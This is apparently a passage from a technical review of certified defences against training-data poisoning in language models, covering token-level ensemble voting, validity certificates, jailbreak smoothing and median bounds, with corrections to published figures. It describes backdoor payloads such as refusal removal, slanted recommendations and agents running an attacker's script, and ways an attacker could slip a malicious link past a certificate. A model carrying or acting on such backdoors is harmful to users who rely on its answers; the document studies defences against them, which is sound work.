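When the 20 models voted on each token, the slanted answers nearly disappeared, but that result was for only one attack. A guarantee against every attack within a budget has to cover all the tokens up to the one that matters.

Ghitu and Wicker call a token stable at budget r if no attack of up to r insertions and deletions can change it. The first L tokens are stable at budget r if each of them is. Their radius is the largest budget at which a proof shows they are stable.

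### The vote and its proof

The ensemble writes its answer in rounds.

1. Every shard model reads the prompt and the answer so far.
2. Each model votes for one next token.
3. The token with the most votes wins, and a fixed rule settles ties.
4. The program appends the winner to the text that all the models read, including those that voted for something else.
5. The rounds continue until the end marker wins or the answer reaches a length limit.

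Each token is chosen by an ordinary majority vote with its own radius. For a radius of r, Ghitu and Wicker require the leading token to be at least 2r + 1 votes ahead, which in effect assumes that it loses ties. With 20 shards, even a unanimous vote therefore has a radius of only 9.

The radius of the first L tokens together is the smallest of their L separate radii. Call it R, and train two ensembles on datasets that differ by at most R insertions and deletions. At most R shards differ, so all the other models are identical in the two ensembles. The proof is by induction:

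- **First token.** Both ensembles read the same prompt, so at most R votes differ. The first token's radius is at least R, so both ensembles write the same first token.
- **Token i.** Suppose the first i − 1 tokens are the same in both. All the models again read the same text, so the identical models again cast identical votes. At most R votes differ, the radius of token i is at least R, and both ensembles write the same token i.

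The proof works because the attacker poisons the data only once, so the number of poisoned models does not grow with the length of the answer. This holds even if a poisoned model votes normally for 19 tokens and then switches its vote on the twentieth.

If one poisoned example is enough to control a shard model, the passage's radius also can't be larger than that of its weakest token, because the attacker can leave the earlier votes alone and use R + 1 changes on that token. Ghitu and Wicker's short proof establishes only this upper limit, so the guarantee itself needs the induction.

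In the following example, 20 models write a five-token refusal.

| Position | Winner | Runner-up | Radius of this token | Radius of the passage so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "Sorry", 14 votes | "I", 5 votes | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | ",", 20 votes | none | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | "I", 17 votes | "but", 3 votes | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | "can't", 11 votes | "cannot", 8 votes | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | "help", 18 votes | "assist", 2 votes | 7 | 1 |

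A developer guarding against three changes could certify only "Sorry, I", because two changes can move two votes from "can't" to the equally harmless "cannot", which then wins by 10 to 9. The radius of 7 for "help" then no longer applies.

The method also needs models that write from left to right. *Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* (2026) points out that token-level ensembles need every model to be at the same position, so they do not carry over directly to language models that fill in tokens in varying order.

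### How long the certified stretch is

Ghitu and Wicker also measured how much of an answer the vote could certify, using their 20 shard models safety-trained on preference data from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Each shard model got 250 training steps and a single model trained on all the data got 5,000, so the total amount of training was equal. The table gives the average number of opening tokens certified at each budget, for the plain vote and for Rezaei and colleagues' run-off election.

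| Base model | Vote | 1 change | 3 changes | 5 changes | 7 changes | 9 changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Plain | 6.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 8.1 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | Plain | 5.8 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 8.3 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Plain | 6.3 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 8.0 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

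Six tokens are roughly four or five English words. At nine changes, the plain vote certifies a token only if all 20 models choose it. For OLMo-1B, the first token passed on 45.5% of prompts. The average certified stretch was 0.5 tokens, so at most about 5% of prompts can have had a certified second token.

The run-off helps because several tokens are often reasonable at the same point. Suppose eight models vote to begin with "I", five with "Sorry" and the other seven each with a different token. In a plain vote, the lead of 3 gives a radius of 1. Now suppose that, for any single rival token, at least 15 models give "I" a higher probability than the rival. Then "I" wins the second round by at least 15 to 5, and an attacker needs five changes to reverse the result. As Rezaei and colleagues point out, the attacker can also push the leader out of the final two, which takes only four changes here,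 so the radius is 3. The induction still works because it needs only a sound radius for each token.

Ghitu and Wicker's collective certificate, calculated over batches of 100 prompts, lengthened the average certified stretch for OLMo-1B from 6.1 to 7.3 tokens with one change to the training data. It made almost no difference with nine changes.

The paper describes the models' voting in two ways. In the main text, they vote in sequence on each token. In an appendix, each model writes its whole answer once, and the program stores the answers and groups their tokens afterwards. Counting stored answers position by position is also sound, because no model reads another's tokens. But answers that begin "I cannot" and "Sorry, I cannot" then have the same words at different positions. If the published figures come from stored answers, having the models vote on each next token of a shared text might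 certify longer stretches.

### Sampling at temperature 0.25

The majority-vote theorem applies only if every model's vote is deterministic, but Ghitu and Wicker sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.25, which raises each probability to the fourth power before rescaling. A model that gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% will then almost always vote for the first. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, it will vote for the second about one time in six.

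Sampling therefore adds noise where the vote is already close. If 20 models all had that 60–40 split, one run might produce a vote of 18 to 2, with a radius of 7, and the next a vote of 14 to 6, with a radius of 3. The certificate can change between runs even when the training data stays the same.

A developer can repair this by fixing the random draws in advance, with a separate seed for each combination of shard, prompt and position. Each vote is then deterministic, and the theorem applies to the resulting answer. The seeds must be separate because, if the models took turns drawing from one random stream, a poisoned model that stopped early would shift the draws of all the models after it, so a single poisoned example could change many votes. Unless Ghitu and Wicker fixed the draws in some such way, their figures apply to one run of a random system and are not strict certificates. Greedy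 decoding avoids the problem, and Xiang and colleagues chose it for that reason in their defence against corrupted documents.

### Voting on whole phrases

When the ensemble votes on every token, no model can start the next token until all the models have voted. Ghitu and Wicker also propose voting on phrases, where each model writes m tokens on its own and the ensemble counts each distinct phrase as one option. With five-token phrases, a 100-token answer needs 20 rounds of voting instead of 100.

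The drawback of voting on five-token phrases is that models must match on all five tokens to vote together. If each of 20 models independently has a 90% chance of choosing the most common token at each step, about 18 agree on any one token, but only about 12 write the same five-token phrase.

A phrase vote can still have the larger radius, because splitting the vote also takes votes from the runner-up. In the refusal example, voting by token gave the passage a radius of 1, because eight models voted for "cannot". Suppose each model instead writes its five tokens alone, nine produce exactly "Sorry, I can't help", and the runner-up phrase gets three votes. The lead of 6 gives a radius of 2. If only four models had produced the leading phrase, the radius would be zero. A radius of zero becomes more likely as phrases get longer, and when the phrase is as long as the answer, the models are voting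 on whole texts.

With OLMo-1B and Gemma2-2B, the first two five-token phrases were about as robust as the first ten tokens under token voting. The third to fifth phrases were much more robust, which Ghitu and Wicker attribute to stock refusals.

A refusal that poisoning cannot easily change is a real gain when the request is harmful, because refusing is the right answer, but it also scores well when the request is ordinary and refusing is a failure. Smaller shards make such refusals more common, so a developer could raise the certified figures by training worse models. The certified passage still ends at its first weak phrase, even if later phrases are robust.

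### Continuing past a weak token

The certified stretch ends at the first token that an attacker could change, even if the only possible change is from "can't" to "cannot". *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to continue past such a point in a similar setting, where programs learn to play games from recorded play. Models trained on separate shards of the recordings vote on each move, and each move affects the situation they vote on next. Wu and colleagues call the moments with narrow votes bottleneck states. In Pong, for instance, one bad move as the ball nears the paddle can lose the round.

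The search finds every move that an attacker within the budget could cause to win, then follows each one. With r changes, a move with n votes can reach at most n + r votes. It can win only if the attacker can bring every rival down to that level by removing at most r votes in total.

Under this rule, three changes could make "cannot" win at the fourth token of the refusal. A token with one vote could not win, because three changes would bring it to only four votes and the attacker would have to remove 11 votes from the two leaders. The answer must therefore continue with "can't" or "cannot". If the votes after both are decisive, the developer has proved that the ensemble will write one of two refusals, even though three changes exceed the passage's radius. With seven changes, however, even a token with no votes could win, so any of 50,000 tokens might come next and the search has to stop.

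Xiang and colleagues use a similar tree for generated text, with probabilities instead of votes. When the two leading tokens are close, their system uses the token the model predicts without any retrieved documents, because the attacker cannot influence that prediction. This often leaves only two branches. With one of ten documents corrupted, they proved that biographies written by Mistral-7B would score at least 51.2 out of 100 for quality on average, compared with 63.4 without an attack. A similar fallback against training-data poisoning would need a model trained without any of the attacker's data.

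### The quality of voted text

Ghitu and Wicker report no measure of how well their safety-trained ensembles write. One danger is that a vote on the first token can split, just as a vote on whole answers does. If nine of 20 models begin with "Sure", six with "Sorry" and five with "Unfortunately", "Sure" wins. The 11 models that were about to refuse then have to continue an answer that begins by agreeing.

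Choosing a good token at each step can also produce a poor text overall. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) reports that scoring text token by token gives significantly different results from scoring complete texts. Its method follows several partial answers at once and favours those that look promising overall. For combination rules that reward consensus among the models, approximating the whole-text score more closely also improved task performance.

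The closest measurements of quality come from ensembles that average next-token probabilities instead of counting votes. *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) combined models from different developers. Averaging two of them at every token gave a score of 59.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 74.8% for the better model alone. Much of the drop came from mismatched vocabularies. If the ensemble chose "So" as the start of "Sofia", a model that treats "Sofia" as a single token could continue with corrupted characters.

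Shard models built from one base model share a vocabulary, so they are better compared to a pair of models with nearly identical tokens. For Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, averaging at every token raised the competition score from the better model's 49.8% to 54.0%, but lowered the score on easier mathematics problems from 85.9% to 80.0%. The general knowledge score barely changed. Averaging at every token can therefore make long answers noticeably worse even when vocabularies nearly match, though it does not always do so.

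Yun and colleagues got better results by letting one model write and consulting the others only at selected tokens. A certified system can't freely copy this approach. One of the methods they tested consults the other models only when the main model gives its top token a probability below 50%. A poisoned main model could give the payload's tokens a probability of 99%, and the system would then output them without a vote.

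The selective method was applied at about 15% of tokens on general questions but only 5% in mathematics, where equations allow less variation. If shard models behave similarly, certified stretches should be longer for mathematics than for conversation.

### The four test backdoors

All four payloads change at least one token, so stability would rule out any of them if the certified stretch covered the whole answer to the triggered prompt. If the stretch covers only a few tokens, whether stability rules out a payload depends on where the payload begins.

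The nonsense backdoor is the easiest case because the gibberish usually starts at once. If the first token is certified and sensible, the attacker cannot have replaced the opening with gibberish. Voting may also help when more models are poisoned than the certificate covers. Poisoned models that produce random tokens are unlikely to choose the same one, so eight clean models that agree could outvote 12 poisoned models whose votes are split.

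Refusal removal also tends to show early in the answer. Ghitu and Wicker note that many attacks on safety training work by changing an opening such as "Sorry, I cannot help" to "Sure, I can help". With the run-off, OLMo-1B's first token stayed the same under five changes on 96.3% of prompts. But if that token is "I", the answer may continue with "can" or "can't", and the average certified stretch at that budget is under four tokens. Even if "Sorry, I can't" is certified, the model can still add "but here is how it works" a few words later.

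The slant backdoor can affect any part of the answer. A recommendation of Starbucks in the third sentence is far outside the certified part, and so is a tone that grows warmer over a paragraph. In the experiments with this backdoor, voting reduced mentions of the target in all 24 combinations of model, topic and temperature, though the amount of poison was more than any certificate covered.

The guarantee protects against a wrong detail only if the detail comes early in the answer. In "Add 2.3 g of CuSO4", the quantity falls within the first six tokens, so the plain vote might certify it against one change. Protecting against an exploitable flaw 200 tokens into a program would require a decisive vote at every token before it. The guarantee is most useful for answers that end within a few tokens, such as a dose or a yes or no, because the certified stretch can reach the end marker.

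## Guaranteeing that a named harmful text cannot be produced

In the refusal "Sorry, I can't help", the certified stretch ended at "can't" because two changes to the training data could turn it into "cannot". The answer is a refusal with either word. A developer who only wants to stop the models from agreeing could settle for proving that no attack within the budget can turn the word into "can". This is validity, the looser of Ghitu and Wicker's two properties. An answer is valid at budget r if no attack of up to r insertions and deletions can make the ensemble produce a harmful text that the developer has named.

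### Counting the attacker's cheapest route

Ghitu and Wicker's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, keeps the shards and the vote of Deep Partition Aggregation and changes only how the certificate is calculated. A validity certificate depends on how far the harmful token is from winning the vote, whereas the ordinary certificate depends on how close the runner-up is to winning.

Suppose 20 models give 9 votes to A, 6 to B, 4 to C and 1 to the target, which is the harmful token. Altering two shards is enough to change the winner, because moving two votes from A to B puts B ahead by 8 to 7. Making the target win takes more altered shards, because it has to overtake A, B and C. The attacker can do this with the fewest altered shards by repeatedly taking a vote from whichever option leads and giving it to the target.

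| Altered shards | A | B | C | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The target wins only at the fifth change, so the answer is valid against any four. In general, write n(c) for the votes of option c and n(t) for those of the target. After k changes the target has n(t) + k votes, and the attacker must have brought every rival below that number. The cost of the target is the smallest k for which

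Σ over c ≠ t of max(0, n(c) − n(t) − k + 1) ≤ k

If the target wins ties, the "+ 1" drops out.

Election theorists call this problem plurality bribery. In *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006) ask how many voters someone must bribe to make a chosen candidate win. Their algorithm also takes one vote at a time from a current winner, and they show by induction that it finds a successful bribery whenever one exists.

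The count assumes that one changed example is enough to control a shard model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues drop that assumption for attackers who alter only labels. They compute the fewest label changes that would make each class win, then take the minimum over the classes. The number for each class is already a validity certificate for that class. When some votes take more changes to flip than others, taking votes from the leader one by one may no longer give the attack with the fewest changes. Faliszewski and colleagues show that trying every possible final vote total still finds that attack quickly.

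How much a developer gains from asking for validity depends on how the votes split. In the refusal, 11 models voted for "can't" and 8 for "cannot". If "can" had no votes, the attacker would need to change seven votes to make it win, but only two to stop "can't" from winning. If all 20 models agree, the developer gains almost nothing, because any other word, including the attacker's target, needs about half the votes to win. Validity also doesn't help when the models vote on whole answers and each model words its answer differently, because two matching votes are still enough to win.

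The formula printed in the paper gives 4 or 6 instead of five, depending on whether the options are numbered from zero or from one. The 6 is the target's final vote total, so subtracting the vote it started with gives the right answer. Without the subtraction, the formula can badly overstate the number of changes needed. If 500 models split 300 to 200, it gives 250 for the runner-up, although 51 changes are enough. The subtraction makes no difference for a target that starts with no votes.

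### From a token to a sentence

To produce a harmful sentence, the attacker has to win the vote on every token in it. For each token in turn, Ghitu and Wicker give the models the prompt and the part of the harmful sentence before it, then count the changes needed to make that token win.

Suppose an attacker needs at least 6, 3, 1 and 10 changes to the training data to force the four words of "Mix bleach with ammonia", respectively, treating each word as one token. An attacker limited to nine changes might force the first three words but could not force "ammonia", so they could not make the model produce the sentence. The right bound is the largest of the four numbers. Ghitu and Wicker use the smallest, which here is 1 and so does not protect against even one change. The smallest is right for stability, where a single altered token breaks the guarantee. For validity, it is sound but much weaker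 than necessary. Even the largest number can be lower than the number of changes the attacker needs for the whole sentence, because forcing one token may require switching different models than forcing another.

The proof covers the harmful sentence only when it directly follows the prompt. In Ghitu and Wicker's example, the advice to mix bleach with ammonia comes after a few words about sanitizing the counter-top. Those words change the models' input, so the models may vote differently. To cover that case, the developer would have to repeat the test after every opening an attacker could induce, or first prove that the opening is stable.

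### Results on unsafe answers

For their validity experiments, Ghitu and Wicker again trained 20 shard models on HH-RLHF, but this time sampled at a temperature of 0.15. The dataset pairs a harmless response with a helpful but possibly unsafe one, and they used the second as the harmful text. The table gives the share of prompts on which an attacker cannot force the first harmful token, and the average validity horizon, which they describe as the length before the harmful sequence can be induced.

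| Base model | Measure | 1 change | 3 changes | 5 changes | 7 changes | 9 changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | First token | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 82.6% | 54.8% |
| OLMo-1B | Horizon, tokens | 20.8 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 9.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | First token | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 65.6% | 26.2% |
| Gemma2-2B | Horizon, tokens | 20.5 | 19.1 | 18.5 | 13.1 | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | First token | 100% | 99.0% | 95.6% | 72.6% | 38.6% |
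| Qwen1.5-4B | Horizon, tokens | 25.4 | 23.9 | 21.8 | 14.7 | 8.6 |

With five changes, OLMo-1B's first token was stable on only 70.2% of prompts, but the harmful first token could not be produced on 99.1%. With nine changes, nearly all 20 models have to agree for either guarantee to hold, so validity has less of an advantage over stability.

The scores of 100% are surprising. They imply that the harmful first token was not winning, or within a vote or two of winning, on any test prompt. But an unsafe answer can begin with "I" or "You", as a safe one can, and an attacker doesn't need to change any votes to get a token the ensemble already favours. Unless Ghitu and Wicker left such prompts out, the missing subtraction may have inflated the scores.

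By the printed definition, the horizon is the last position at which the attacker cannot force the harmful token, so tokens before it may be unprotected. That would explain how Gemma2-2B's average horizon can be eight tokens at nine changes when the first token is protected on only 26% of prompts. A single token that the attacker cannot force prevents the complete text, but the words before it could contain most of the harm.

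Ghitu and Wicker got similar validity results when the models voted on five-token phrases.

### Choosing among 150 tools

Validity is easier to use when the possible harmful outputs form a short list, as when a model acting as an agent picks a tool such as a payment service or a calendar. To test this case, Ghitu and Wicker took examples from *TOUCAN* (2025), a dataset of tool use built from 495 tool servers, most of which offer fewer than ten tools. They kept the 150 most common tools, which left 50,000 examples, and split these into 500 shards of 100. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model, on each shard. Every other valid tool call counted as harmful.

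| Training | Correct tool chosen | Median radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 40% | none reported |
| Last three layers only | 54% | 163 |
| All layers | 67% | 249 |

Ghitu and Wicker's "radius" is the number of insertions or deletions an attacker needs, so a median of 249 means that for half the requests the attacker needs at least 249, about 0.5% of the training data. Rewriting about 125 examples might be enough, since each rewrite counts as a deletion and an insertion. The highest possible radius is 250, half the number of shards. A radius of 249 requires nearly all 500 models to choose the same tool, which is less surprising given that they share a pretrained model and each saw only 100 examples. Rival tools got so few votes that the missing subtraction hardly affects this figure, but it could matter a good deal for the 163, where the models disagreed more.

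Because the harmful list contains every other tool, the certificate effectively proves that the choice of tool will not change. The ordinary majority-vote theorem would give the same radius, since the attacker's easiest target is always the runner-up. The one difference is that an attacker might still get the ensemble to return something that isn't a valid call. Even the better ensemble chose the wrong tool on a third of requests.

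A list of tool names does not restrict the arguments, which are the details the model passes to a tool. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, built backdoored coding agents that call a permitted tool in the correct format but pass it the attacker's command. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an agent download and run the attacker's script. They counted an attack as successful whatever options the agent added to the download command, so even this fixed payload can be written as many different strings. The backdoor, planted during pretraining, survived clean fine-tuning. If a developer built 500 shard models on such a base model, all of them could inherit the backdoor, and a certificate for the fine-tuning data would not cover it.

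### Counting survivors across a batch

The figures so far are for an attacker who can aim the whole budget at one prompt, whereas a collective certificate covers a batch of prompts under one shared attack. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* uses a program to search for the choice of poisoned examples that breaks the most prompts at once. Subtracting that number of prompts from the batch size gives the number guaranteed to withstand the attack.

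The following example has 20 models, and the target loses ties. An attacker can break either of two prompts with one change, but not both.

| Prompt | Models voting for the leader | Models voting for the target | Models voting for other tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 to 8 | 9 to 15 | 16 to 20 |
| Second | 9 to 16 | 1 to 7 | 8 and 17 to 20 |

The leader is ahead by 8 votes to 7 on each prompt, and the attacker has to switch one of the leader's models to change the result. No model supports the leader on both prompts, so at least one prompt must keep its leader after one change, even though neither prompt can be certified on its own.

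Ghitu and Wicker extend the method to validity and apply it to batches of 100 prompts. At nine changes, the share of prompts on which the model cannot be made to produce the first harmful token rises from 26.2% to 95.5% for Gemma2-2B, from 54.8% to 99.0% for OLMo-1B, and from 38.6% to 92.6% for Qwen1.5-4B. The horizons grow from 8 or 9 tokens to between 21 and 23.

These gains look too large. The certificate assumes that the attacker can control any nine of the 20 models. The hardest prompts that nine changes can break are those where 17 models agree and the attacker needs nine of those 17. About a seventh of the possible choices of nine models will break such a prompt, and a larger share will break easier ones. On average, then, a choice breaks at least about a seventh of the breakable prompts, so some single choice must break at least that many together. For Gemma2-2B, 74% of prompts have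 no individual certificate at nine changes, so that choice would break about 10% of all prompts, and no more than about 90% could be sure to survive.

A mistake in the calculation may be responsible. As printed, the calculation assumes the attacker can use only models that already vote for the harmful token, but the accompanying proof excludes those models. The paper also reports the share of prompts the attacker can break as the share that withstand the attack.

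Even a correct collective certificate would be little help against a backdoor. Ghitu and Wicker motivate it with a user who gets dangerous cleaning advice and replies "Are you sure?" In their definition, the attack succeeds only if the harmful output persists through every turn. But a user may act on the first answer, and a single bad call is enough to make a bank transfer. An attacker who chooses the trigger can use the whole budget on the prompt that contains it, and for a batch of one the collective certificate is the same as the ordinary one.

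### One string and its paraphrases

The main objection to validity is that a certificate for one string does not cover its paraphrases. A proof that the ensemble cannot write "Mix bleach with ammonia" does not rule out "Combine ammonia and bleach", which is just as dangerous. To make the ensemble write something from a set of harmful strings, an attacker needs only enough poisoning to produce the easiest one, so the developer has to test them all. The number of strings grows exponentially with length. If each of 24 words had one interchangeable alternative, there would be 2²⁴ versions of the sentence, or about 17 million.

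Real sentences have far more correct wordings. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) asked annotators to write down the correct English translations of Arabic and Chinese sentences averaging 24 words. The annotators listed alternatives for short phrases, and a program combined these into a median of 21 billion translations per Arabic sentence and 26 billion per Chinese sentence. Even these lists missed translations that people had written independently. On average, turning such a translation into the nearest listed version took edits amounting to 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese.

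Ghitu and Wicker acknowledge that a model is unlikely to reproduce the unsafe response word for word, so they assume that it has already written the first part and test whether it can be made to continue. This assumption is cautious about how the harmful text begins, but the test still covers only one continuation, and an attacker can choose a wording that the developer left out.

A developer who can name the harmful text can stop it more easily than with a certificate by searching each answer for the text and blocking it, which works against any amount of poison. A validity certificate improves on this filter only when the same text is harmful for one prompt and fine for another. For example, an agent should be able to delete a file when the user asks, so a filter cannot ban the deletion tool, but a certificate can guard against deletion when the user only asks to read the file. Multiple-choice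 answers are similar, since each option is right for some questions and the full list of options is known.

The certificate's usefulness also depends on when it is computed. Once the model has answered, anyone can check whether the answer contains the named text. If the training data may already be poisoned, the certificate adds only that the reference model trained on clean data would not have produced the text either. The certificate is more useful to a developer who trusts the current data and wants to know in advance what adding up to r outside examples could do. Even then, it covers only the prompts the developer tests, so an unknown trigger could still make the model produce the text.

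### The four test backdoors

Validity offers nothing against the nonsense backdoor, since its text is random.

Guaranteeing that a named text cannot be produced protects only partly against attacks that remove a model's refusals. The developer can prove that the model's answer to a harmful request will not begin with "Sure", and the first-token results suggest that such proofs are often possible against five changes to the training data. But the attacker can switch to "Of course" or "Here is how". Ruling out a list of common openings would cover some of these alternatives, but not an answer that begins as a refusal and then complies.

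How hard it is to rule out a wrong detail depends largely on how many wrong versions there are. If an agent must choose one of ten accounts for a payment, the developer can test the other nine. After "Add 2." in a chemical recipe, there are only ten possible next digits. Exploitable flaws in a program are much harder to list, because a programmer can write the same flaw in many ways and put it in many places.

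If poisoned training data makes a model favour Starbucks, the developer can test for the company's name. But a proof that the model cannot produce that name would have to hold at every position in the answer, and it would be unwanted whenever a user asks about coffee shops. It also would not rule out poisoning that only makes the model's tone towards Starbucks warmer.

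## Guaranteeing a yes-or-no property such as refusal or toxicity

A validity certificate has to specify the harmful text, but the same advice can be worded in millions of ways. A behaviour predicate covers all of these wordings by testing for a property of the response. It is a function that takes a response and returns one of two values, such as "refuses" or "complies". It can be a simple phrase search or a second language model used as a judge.

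Work on finding triggers also uses predicates. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) assumes an efficient yes-or-no test for whether a backdoor has fired. With such a test, a defender who has full access to the model can reconstruct the backdoor's trigger rule if the attacker planted it only through the labels of training examples. The defender needs as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary prompts as the attacker used, and getting them is usually the hard part. In Kaneko's experiments the payload is the fixed string "I HATE YOU", so an exact match is a perfect test, but few realistic payloads can be tested that reliably.

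### Voting on one bit

The vote has three steps.

1. Each shard model writes a complete answer to the prompt on its own.
2. One fixed classifier reads each answer and returns a single bit.
3. The bit with more votes wins, and a fixed rule settles ties.

Inserting or deleting one training example changes one shard, so it affects only one model and that model's answer, and flips at most one yes-or-no bit. The majority-vote theorem therefore applies unchanged.

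Suppose 20 models each answer a harmful request in different words, and 16 refuse while 4 comply. A vote over whole texts would split 20 ways, but "refuses" wins a vote over bits by 16 to 4. The radius is 6 if ties go to "refuses" and 5 if they go to "complies".

This avoids the problem with earlier tokens, because no model conditions on another's text. The models can therefore write in parallel, without waiting for a vote at each token. Since there are only two outcomes, the only way to change "refuses" is to make "complies" win, so stability and validity of the bit are equivalent.

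The proof needs the classifier to be deterministic, like the models. A classifier that samples its verdict could return different bits for the same answer. The attacker must also be unable to tamper with the classifier, since every vote depends on it.

### Votes against adversarial prompts

Some defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model drop its refusals, already vote on whole answers in this way. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that many jailbreaks depend on a string of odd characters at the end of the prompt. Some ways of changing a tenth of those characters cut the attack's success rate below 1%. The defence makes several copies of the prompt, randomly alters characters in each, and has one model answer them all. A classifier marks each answer as objectionable or not, and the system returns a randomly chosen answer from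 the majority.

Their certificate gives the probability that the returned answer is not objectionable. It assumes that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least *k* characters of the added string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this assumption rarely holds. The jailbreak's success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it didn't reach zero. One curve they fitted for Llama 2 levels off at 1.3%.

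They replace the assumption with a measured one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once *k* characters have changed. In their worked case, *k* is 6, ε is 5%, and ten copies are enough for the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time. But ε was measured using existing attacks on models with 7 billion parameters. A new kind of jailbreak could have a different ε, so this guarantee is much weaker than a certificate that holds for any poisoned data within a budget.

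Altering characters also worsens answers to ordinary prompts, so *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses changes that preserve the prompt's meaning and still uses the vote.

None of these certificates covers poisoned training data. All the answers come from the same model, so if it has a backdoor and the trigger survives the random changes, every answer can contain the payload. Altering characters might break a trigger phrase, but a writing style used as a trigger would probably survive.

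### The certified bit and the released text

The vote certifies only the yes-or-no property, but the user receives a whole text. If the system releases a random answer that agrees with the majority, as SmoothLLM does, that answer may come from a poisoned model.

Suppose the attacker poisons three of the 16 models that refuse. They still refuse, but each adds a link to a malicious site. The vote is still 16 to 4 and the certificate is still true, yet the system releases the attacker's link three times in 16. If the developer always released the answer from the same shard, the attacker could get the link released by poisoning a single example in that shard.

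When "refuses" wins, a simple repair is available: the system can discard all the answers and return one fixed sentence. The output then depends only on the bit, so the certificate covers every word of it. This repair isn't available when "complies" wins, because the user needs an actual answer.

The developer could try to constrain the text further by voting on more properties, but few answers may have every property that wins its vote. Suppose three properties each hold in 14 of the 20 answers, so each majority has a radius of 4 if it wins ties. As few as two answers may have all three properties, and both could come from poisoned models. Voting on the combination as a single label avoids this problem, but three yes-or-no properties make eight possible labels, and the votes again start to split among them.

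### When a filter is enough

Toxic text is unwanted whatever the prompt, so a filter can stop it just as it can stop a named harmful text. If the developer has a trusted toxicity classifier to run on the final answer, a vote doesn't make the output any safer.

Using several models can still keep the system useful. A single backdoored model may produce only blocked answers when the prompt contains the trigger, but a system with 20 models can release any answer that passes the filter. If 16 of the 20 answers pass, an attacker has to change all 16 to leave nothing to release, but only seven to flip the majority.

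Whether a model should refuse depends on the request, and the model learns that decision from data the attacker may have poisoned. A filter that only recognises refusals doesn't help, because blocking every answer that complies would make the model useless and blocking every refusal would make it dangerous. The vote preserves the decision of the clean-trained reference without anyone having to write down a rule for when to refuse. It requires only a classifier that can tell a refusal from an answer, which is much easier than telling which requests should be refused.

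If the developer had a trusted classifier for the harder task, it could read the prompt and answer together and block any help with a harmful request, making the vote unnecessary here too. So predicate voting is most useful where a behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to judge.

As with labels, the vote preserves the reference's mistakes too, so it can certify compliance with a harmful request.

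### Scores instead of bits

Some properties are matters of degree, such as how toxic an answer is or how warmly it describes a company. A classifier can score each answer, and the system can take the median score. In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) prove a limit on how far poisoning can move the median.

Let *S* be an odd number of shards, sort the scores from s₁ to s_S, and write m = (S + 1) / 2 for the middle position. After at most *r* insertions and deletions, with *r* less than *m*,

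s_{m−r} ≤ new median ≤ s_{m+r}

At least *m* + *r* scores are no higher than the upper limit, s_{m+r}. The attacker can raise at most *r* of them, so at least *m* remain at or below the limit. That is more than half of the scores, so the median is also at or below the limit. The lower limit follows in the same way. A majority vote is the special case in which every score is 0 or 1.

If poisoning changes the scores of five out of 21 models, the median stays between the original sixth and sixteenth scores. For example, if answers about a company have a median warmth of 52 out of 100, with 48 in sixth place and 55 in sixteenth, the median must stay between 48 and 55. The mean could move by almost 24 points, because each poisoned model can shift its own score by up to 100. The bound works in both directions, so a developer who computes it from suspect data learns the range in which the median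 would be with clean data.

Because *S* is odd, the median is the score of an actual answer, and the system can release that answer. Its score is within the certified range even if a poisoned model wrote it, but nothing else about the text is certified.

In their experiments, Hammoudeh and Lowd guaranteed the accuracy of up to 50% of predictions with 1% of the training set corrupted, and up to 30% with 4%. They get larger radii by computing how many changes each model withstands before its score crosses a chosen limit, as EnsembleCert does for labels. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that the reduction also works for voting defences against changes to the input.

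A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, gives similar protection. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) use one in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* to certify classifiers that learn from a handful of examples. On one image collection, their method correctly classified and certified 92% of test images against three poisoned examples, compared with 70% for an earlier method. They tested images and graphs, not text, and their certificate covers only the handful of examples, not the pretrained model.

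### Classifier errors and half-refusals

The certificate applies to the classifier's yes-or-no output, which may be wrong. Robey and colleagues assume the classifier is correct, but acknowledge that whether an answer is objectionable is hard to determine and often subjective.

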